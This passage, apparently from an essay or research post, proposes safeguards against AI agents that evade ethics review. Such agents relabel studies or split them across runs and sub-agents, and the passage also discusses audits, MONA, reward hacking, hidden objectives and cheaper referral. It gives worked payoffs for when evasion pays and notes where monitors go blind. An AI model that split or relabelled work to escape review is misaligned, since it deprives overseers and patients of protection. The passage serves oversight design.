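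A running project record would catch this. Each run and each sub-agent adds to it through software that the agent can't edit. The triggers apply to the combined record, which holds the message texts, the patients contacted, the data sources, the estimated risk and the question each step is meant to answer. When the agent prepares the fifth clinic's run, the record shows a second wording with the same outcome measure, and the trigger fires before that wording goes out. By then, the patients at the first four clinics have received only an ordinary reminder.

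There is little evidence for this remedy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines harm that a monitor can detect only by considering several messages together, but there seems to be no published test of a record kept across separate runs.

Anthropic uses a classifier to check work that passes between agents within a session. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it out, while it can still distinguish the agent's choices from the user's requests. It also checks the sub-agent's full history when the work comes back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

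In the hospital case, the software could attach a label to each piece of data. The list of non-responders would carry the label "from private appointment records" wherever it was sent. If a sub-agent received the names for a web search, the label would show the sub-agent, or the software running the search, that the search was about to join private records to public ones.

The record shows which patients took part in what, so a leak could do harm. The hospital should store patient numbers in it and keep the key elsewhere. After a year of reminders, nearly every project will share patients with every other, and a trigger that counted them all together would fire constantly, so someone has to decide which questions belong together. The record also doesn't cover a contractor who keeps separate files.

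### Hold back the bonus until an audit

In the earlier reward example, relabelling stopped being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passed 20%. If auditors recognise every relabelled run they check, the hospital has to audit 20% of runs to reach that threshold. If they recognise only half, it has to audit 40%, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The audit also has to come before the reward, because once a developer has updated a model on a reward, they can't simply take it back if an audit later finds a problem. Developers could ensure this order by withholding every escalation bonus until someone has audited the whole run, and giving no bonus for unaudited runs. But that doesn't reduce the 40%, since an agent that refers its study honestly has to wait as well.

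It works better to treat the decision to refer a study differently from the decision to go ahead without review. When an agent refers a study, the reviewers' answer shows whether it was right to, so the developer can give the bonus for a correct referral at once. The developer needs an audit only when the agent went ahead, to check whether it was entitled to.

Say the hospital audits a share *c* of runs and the audit recognises half of all relabelling. An agent that relabels ends up with 10 if nobody audits the run, −7 if the audit catches it, and 13 if the audit wrongly passes it. On average that is

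10(1 − *c*) + *c*(0.5 × −7 + 0.5 × 13) = 10 − 7*c*

Honest referral is still worth 9, so relabelling stops paying when *c* exceeds one in seven.

| When the agent gets the bonus | Runs to audit if the audit catches every case | Runs to audit if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| At once, for either decision | 20% | 40% |
| After an audit, for either decision | 20% | 40% |
| At once for a confirmed referral, after an audit for going ahead | 6% | 14% |

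The method works only because it stops rewarding the agent for an unchecked claim that it needed no review. The main drawback is slower training, because the model can't learn from a run until the audit is over. The method fails if the auditor keeps making the same mistake, since training will then reward whatever kind of relabelling the auditor passes.

### Remove the gain from later steps

Another approach changes how the agent learns from a reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent scores well through an undesired strategy that depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. This is close to a definition of splitting. For example, drawing up a list of non-responders achieves little until another step searches for them.

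In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so the agent can learn to set up a trick in step one that earns a reward in step five. MONA removes this delayed credit and trains the agent on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

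In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. When it was trained with MONA, with each step scored the same way, its measured reward was lower but its code did better on separate, harder tests. An agent that writes its own work order and then does the work is in a similar position.

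MONA would probably help more with splitting than with relabelling, because it doesn't prevent tricks that succeed in a single step. A label such as "improve reminder wording at 12 clinics" might win the overseer's approval by itself.

MONA can also make an agent less capable, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a toy problem in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the published results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer led to none, and the agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, which may explain much of that drop.

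MONA doesn't combine easily with a bonus that depends on an audit. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, reward hacking came back when the overseer's approval depended on how the rest of the task turned out, and an audit of the whole run uses that kind of information. A developer may therefore have to choose between the two. For long studies with many sub-agents, it is probably safer to train on approval of each step and use the audit only to decide whether the agent is fit for use. Training on the audit also carries another risk, because models trained against a monitor can learn to hide the behaviour it penalises.

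### Make asking cheap

The measures described so far make evasion less rewarding, but a hospital can also make referral less burdensome. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies through 35 ethics boards after the coordinating centres' own boards had approved them. The median wait for a final decision was 38.5 days and the longest was 139.

Waits like that give researchers a motive to avoid review. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a social scientist describes abandoning experiments at the mere thought of not getting approval. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) reports an anonymous survey by Gerald Koocher and Patricia Keith-Spiegel in which investigators admitted deceiving boards that they considered unjust. The survey can't show how common such deception is because its respondents chose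 to take part.

In the reward example, review cut the value of the reminder project from 10 to 6. Suppose half of that loss came from waiting and half from dropping the frightening message. If the board answered within the same week, the reviewed project would be worth 8 and an honest referral 11. Under the original reward rule, relabelling would then stop being worthwhile at a 10% chance of getting caught instead of 20%, so an audit that recognised half of the cases it checked would need to cover 20% of runs instead of 40%. The hospital shouldn't try to recover the other 2 points, because the board has to be free to reject the message.

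The one-page screening that Fiscella and colleagues propose would suit this well, and even a quick approval leaves a document for someone to check later, which an exemption may not. The revised online form for exempt research also turns away studies it can't handle more quickly than before. In a demonstration reported by the Association for Psychological Science, an investigator using it learned in under four minutes that a project needed a person's attention. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes scaling the review of AI projects to their maturity and their potential effect on people. Whatever the process, the software should fill in the form from the project record, so that the agent can't understate the risk.

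The agent also has to notice when it should ask, and current training does little to teach this. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 coding and database tasks, or made them unclear, and let models ask for them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time when it had every fact, but 39.3% when it had to notice what was missing or unclear and ask.

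They then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. These results are encouraging, but a good question in those tests always helped the model finish its work, whereas asking an ethics board a question may mean the agent has to give up the reminder it would have chosen.

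Models also differ in how readily they ask. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once that figure passed about 53%, and GPT-5-nano once it passed about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake counted four times as much against it as asking, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A developer should therefore measure a model's threshold before relying on it, and tell the model how much worse a mistake is than asking.

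A developer could also give a larger reward for doubts raised before the first message than for doubts raised halfway through. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing over a decision is most useful before the agent commits itself, and becomes less useful as side effects build up.

### What about admitting a breach afterwards?

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They gave the trained model objectives to keep secret, such as booking only one expensive airline. When questioned, it nearly always admitted having a hidden objective, while the untrained model never did. But it still pursued those objectives about as often as before. Such training would help an auditor who questions the model, but it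 would not stop the messages from reaching the patients.

This was training on examples, and rewarding admissions is harder to get right. With the original rewards and a 25% chance of getting caught, relabelling and staying silent is worth 13 − (20 × 0.25) = 8, and an honest referral is worth 9. An agent that goes ahead and then confesses keeps the 10 for the project, minus a penalty. If the penalty is below 1, the agent does better by skipping review and confessing than by asking first. If it is above 2, an agent that has already skipped review does better by staying silent. The developer would have to set the penalty between 1 and 2 without knowing the chance of getting caught. It would be safer to treat confessions as useful evidence and put most of the reward on asking early.

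### The hospital study under the new rules

The agent drafts three reminders, and no trigger fires. It then writes code that gives each patient one of the three and records who attends. That code sets off the trigger before any message goes out, whatever the work order says.

The software fills in a one-page summary with the three texts, the assignment code, the 12 clinics and the 6,000 patients. The reviewer sees that one message is new and frightening, and passes the study to the board. The board approves the other two messages. Weeks later, the agent gives a sub-agent the names of the non-responders to look up. Because the names carry their "private" label and the determination covers only messages and attendance, the search stops until someone reviews it.

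The bonus must also be smaller than the 2 points that review takes away. With quick screening, a reviewed project is worth 8 points, and a bonus of 3 would raise that to 11. A plain reminder that needs no review is worth only 10, plus a bonus if someone audits it. The agent could therefore do better by adding a pointless experiment to a harmless mailing and referring it for review.

With a bonus of 1.5, an honest referral is worth 9.5. If audits detect half of all cases and the bonus for going ahead is withheld until an audit, relabelling is worth 10 − 7.75*c*, where *c* is the share of runs audited. Relabelling is then worth less than an honest referral once the hospital audits more than about 6.5% of runs, or one in 15, compared with two in five under the original scheme.

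The penalty for false alarms also needs a limit. In the milder version of the study, with two polite reminders already in use, the trigger would still fire, and the reviewers might answer that no review was needed. If the agent lost 2 points for that referral, training would teach it to avoid the trigger next time. A referral that a trigger required should therefore earn the bonus whatever the reviewers decide, and only referrals that no trigger required should count as false alarms.
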